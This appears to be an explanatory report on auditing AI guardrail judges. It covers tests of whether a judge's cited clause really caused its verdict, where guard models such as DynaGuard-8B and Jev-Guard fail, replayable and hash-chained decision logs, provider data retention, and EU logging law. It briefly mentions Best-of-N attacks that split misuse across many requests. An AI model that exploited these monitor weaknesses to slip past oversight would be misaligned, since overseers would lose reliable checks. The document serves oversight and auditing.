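To test a judge's citation, a reviewer can remove the cited clause from the policy and have the judge assess the same text again. If clause 2 was the reason for blocking the refund, the verdict should change to "safe". The reviewer can also reverse the clause to read "The shop refunds clearance items to the customer's card." A judge that reacts to any mention of clearance items could pass the removal test and fail this one.

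The test needs a control, because some judges change their verdicts after any edit. The reviewer should also remove a clause that the judge didn't cite, such as the one on managers' approval, which should make no difference. For N texts that the judge flagged, the effect of the cited clause is

effect = (1/N) × Σ_i 1[f(x_i | s − c_i) = safe] − (1/N) × Σ_i 1[f(x_i | s − u_i) = safe]

Here f is the judge's verdict on text x_i, s is the full policy, c_i is the cited clause and u_i is an uncited one. Each bracket is 1 if the verdict becomes "safe" and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, removing the cited clause changes 80 of 100 verdicts to "safe" and removing an uncited one changes 15, so the effect is 65 percentage points. Each text should break only one clause, because if a text breaks two, the judge should still flag it after the reviewer removes one of those clauses from the policy.

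Li and colleagues ran a similar test on three judges, removing from the policy the clauses that each text violated, whether or not the judge had cited them. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to follow whatever policy it receives, did so in only 36%. In the rest, it still called the text unsafe although no remaining clause forbade it.

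When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three judges passed almost everything. DynaGuard-8B therefore needed some policy to flag a text, but often didn't need the clause that the text had broken. The comparison may make Qwen3-4B look better than it is, because its F1 with the full policy was only 27%. If a judge missed a violation with the full policy, a "safe" verdict after the removal doesn't show what it read.

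On another test set, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to an average of 74% when the researchers reordered the clauses without changing their wording. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, gave consistent verdicts only 66% of the time.

LPG, which was trained on varied lists of clauses, scored 72.2% on a benchmark that included shuffled policies and policies without the violated clause, while DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. The overall score combines several kinds of case, so it doesn't show how often the clause LPG cites caused its verdict.

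Hu and colleagues edited rules instead of removing them. They wrote 30 cases in which the edit should change the verdict and 30 in which it should not. Jev-Guard gives two outputs, a choice between "compliant" and "violation" and a separate rating of "safe" or "unsafe":

| Output | Right when the verdict should change | Right when it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
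| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

One edit to the rule cut the time a company may store data from 90 days to 30. In all six cases that this made illegal, the first output stayed at "compliant" while the second correctly changed to "unsafe". But the second output also rated 14-day storage "unsafe" in six control cases, although both versions of the rule allow it. Without those control cases, the second output would have looked perfect. A log that stored only one of the two outputs would not show that they contradicted each other.

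These 60 hand-made cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and neither study tested the largest models. They still show that the clause number a judge cites needs testing before anyone treats it as the reason for a decision.

A written explanation needs a further test, because a clause can affect the verdict for a different reason than the one the explanation gives. If the judge writes that it blocked the refund because the lamp was on clearance, the reviewer can change only that fact in the text and run the judge again. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

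### One log entry, field by field

Here is an invented entry for the blocked refund:

| Field | Entry | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | R-20417 | Finds the conversation and later entries about it |
| Hash of the text | 7c1e…a94f | Confirms that a stored copy is the text the judge read |
| Policy version and clause | Refunds, version 12, clause 2 | Gives the exact wording in force at the time |
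| Judge version | refund-judge 2.1, prompt 8 | Identifies the model and instructions to run again |
| Score | 0.91 | Shows how strongly the judge suspected a violation |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Shows whether the score called for a flag |
| Action | Blocked reply, offered store credit | Shows what happened to the customer |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Places the decision before or after any update |
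| Reviewer | Staff member 27, upheld the block | Shows who checked it and what they decided |
| Appeal result | Overturned, £40 refunded to card | Marks the flag as a false positive |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. If the shop keeps the text, it has to store it separately.

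A replay means running the same check on the same material to see whether it gives the same verdict. The reviewer needs the text, the policy version, the judge version, and settings such as the amount of reasoning allowed. The reviewer then compares the new score with the threshold to get the decision. The hash can't replace the text in a replay, because the judge needs the text itself. Without running a model, the reviewer can still do a smaller check by comparing the recorded score with the threshold. Here, 0.91 is above 0.80, so the software acted as the shop had configured it.

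If the ordering system had wrongly labelled the lamp as a clearance item and passed that label to the judge, a replay would not have revealed the mistake. The judge would have cited clause 2 again, which is the right clause for a clearance item. The shop therefore has to store the facts it supplied to the judge as well as the conversation.

Other guardrails need further fields:

- A streaming check may have read only half the answer when it raised the flag, so the entry should record where the text stopped.
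- A cascade needs the score and threshold of each stage.
- A payment check needs the amount already paid that day.
- An activation probe needs the version of the model it guards.

Replay is hardest when the shop rents its judge from another company. The judge version may then be only a name, and the provider can change the model behind it. OpenAI warns that customers may have to recalibrate their thresholds after an upgrade, which implies that the same text can get a different score. The provider can also withdraw the model. According to a note in Temporal's code, a request to a retired model returns a "not found" error, and no retry will succeed. The shop could ask a newer model, but that would provide a second opinion rather than replay the original decision.

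The shop can protect itself by saving the judge's complete output when the decision is made, or by using a downloadable model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and keeping a copy. Even the same model can give slightly different scores on different chips, because the chips round numbers differently. Rerunning the lamp decision should give a score near 0.91, but a score that was originally 0.801 might fall on the other side of the threshold. Fixed rules avoid this problem if the shop saves their inputs.

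### Hash-chained logs

An audit trail is of little use if the company can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry invalidates the hash of every entry after it.

The shop should also add new entries instead of filling in blanks later. The decision on the lamp, the staff review and the appeal then become three linked entries. To show the arithmetic, let one number stand for each entry's contents: 91 for the score, 27 for the reviewer and 40 for the refund. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds the new number and keeps the last three digits:

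H_i = (17 × H_(i−1) + m_i) mod 1000, with H_0 = 0

Suppose an employee later changes the score from 0.91 to 0.82, to make the judge look less sure of its mistake.

| Entry | Contents | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | 91, changed to 82 | 91 | 82 |
| 2. Staff review | 27 | 574 | 421 |
| 3. Appeal | 40 | 798 | 197 |

If the employee changes only the score, the first entry no longer matches its hash of 91. If the employee corrects that hash as well, the second entry's hash of 574 no longer matches, and so on down the chain. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find different contents with the same hash. (With the toy function, changing the score from 91 to 1,091 would go unnoticed.)

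An employee who controls the whole log can alter it and recompute all three hashes, and the chain will still be consistent. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold a copy of the original final hash, 798. Without that copy, someone could also delete the appeal from the end of the log undetected, because the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every decision. If the shop records only blocked replies, the chain can be intact and still contain no trace of a missed violation. The chain also can't show that the judge was right, since the entry for the lamp would be just as secure if the appeal had failed.

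### Keeping the evidence or protecting privacy

Replaying a decision requires the text, which may contain a patient's diagnosis or a client's legal papers. Some businesses therefore use AI models under zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. It now keeps prompts and answers from those models for 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer.

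Anthropic introduced the rule because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N attacks, in which each variation of a prompt may look like an ordinary failed request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves have used credentials stolen from customers, which is hard for a provider to detect without comparing traffic over time.

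Press reports differ on what Anthropic's data retention rule covers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) said in August that it applied to business customers who want Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September, CX Today ran the headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the rule would continue for non-enterprise subscribers.

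Anthropic's own list, *Covered Models*, is clearer. The rule applies to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Other Claude models keep their existing terms. The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. For a limited time, eligible organisations can use the three Fable models, but not the Mythos ones, with zero retention in their internal business applications.

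By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic calls this log tamper-proof and says reviewers can't suppress or change its entries, but doesn't explain how it works. The log records who read a conversation, so it wouldn't show why a classifier had flagged it.

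Anthropic and OpenAI are both building systems that leave the text with the customer. Anthropic plans to introduce its system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
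| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who can review a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged conversations | No conversations, if the customer opts for fully automated review | The type and severity of the problem |

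These designs protect privacy better, but they make decisions harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI can act against a customer based on an alert whose text its staff have never seen. If the alert was a false alarm, the customer can examine it and share the relevant text in an appeal, but a customer that was misusing the model would have a strong reason to withhold it. The provider also can't have its own experts label a sample of flags to estimate precision, so it depends on customers to label them.

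Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, even for customers already approved for it.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The shop could delete the conversation after 30 days but keep the policy version, score, threshold and hash for a year. If the customer complained on day 40, the shop could no longer replay the decision from its own files. But if she had saved the exact text that the judge read, the shop could use the hash to prove that her copy matched. For short messages, the shop should mix a secret key into the hash, since anyone could hash the word "yes" and look for a match. Hu and colleagues conclude that real logs would need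 access controls and should hold as little personal data as possible, though they didn't test this at scale.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws require parts of such a record, though neither was written mainly for chatbot guardrails. Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which store material that their users provide. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the article requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service restricts a user's material for being illegal or against its terms. The restrictions include removing a post, hiding it or showing it to fewer people.

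Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a guide for online platforms, says the statement must include the decision, the legal ground or clause of the platform's terms behind it, the facts, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. A platform whose AI judge removes a post therefore needs to cite a clause it can defend, and a category code alone is unlikely to be enough.

Article 17 would cover a post that someone wrote with a chatbot and published on a platform. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot's answer that a guardrail blocks before the user sees it, because the model, not the user, produced that text. On this reading, the shop wouldn't have to give the customer a statement of reasons for the blocked refund offer, and Article 17 wouldn't have required Anthropic to disclose its hidden safeguard on Fable 5.

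The EU's AI Act requires logs, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in recruitment or to assess a person's creditworthiness, as well as AI safety components in certain regulated products. A chatbot that screens job applicants would probably count, while the shop's refund assistant probably wouldn't. Three articles set out the main duties:

- **Article 12:** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
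- **Article 19:** The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26:** Organisations that use the system must do the same with the logs under their control.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these three articles without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For those products, the European Commission can limit some requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

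Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment chatbot that a private firm launches in 2027 and never significantly redesigns might therefore never have to keep these logs.

A company can meet the six-month minimum without keeping every conversation for that long. Article 12 describes the purposes of the log but lists its fields only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention a policy clause, a judge version or a threshold, so a company could comply and still be unable to replay a disputed decision. The European Union has also given its AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, the power to order companies it supervises to retain any data needed to check their compliance. Such an order can't recover a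 conversation that the company already deleted after 30 days.
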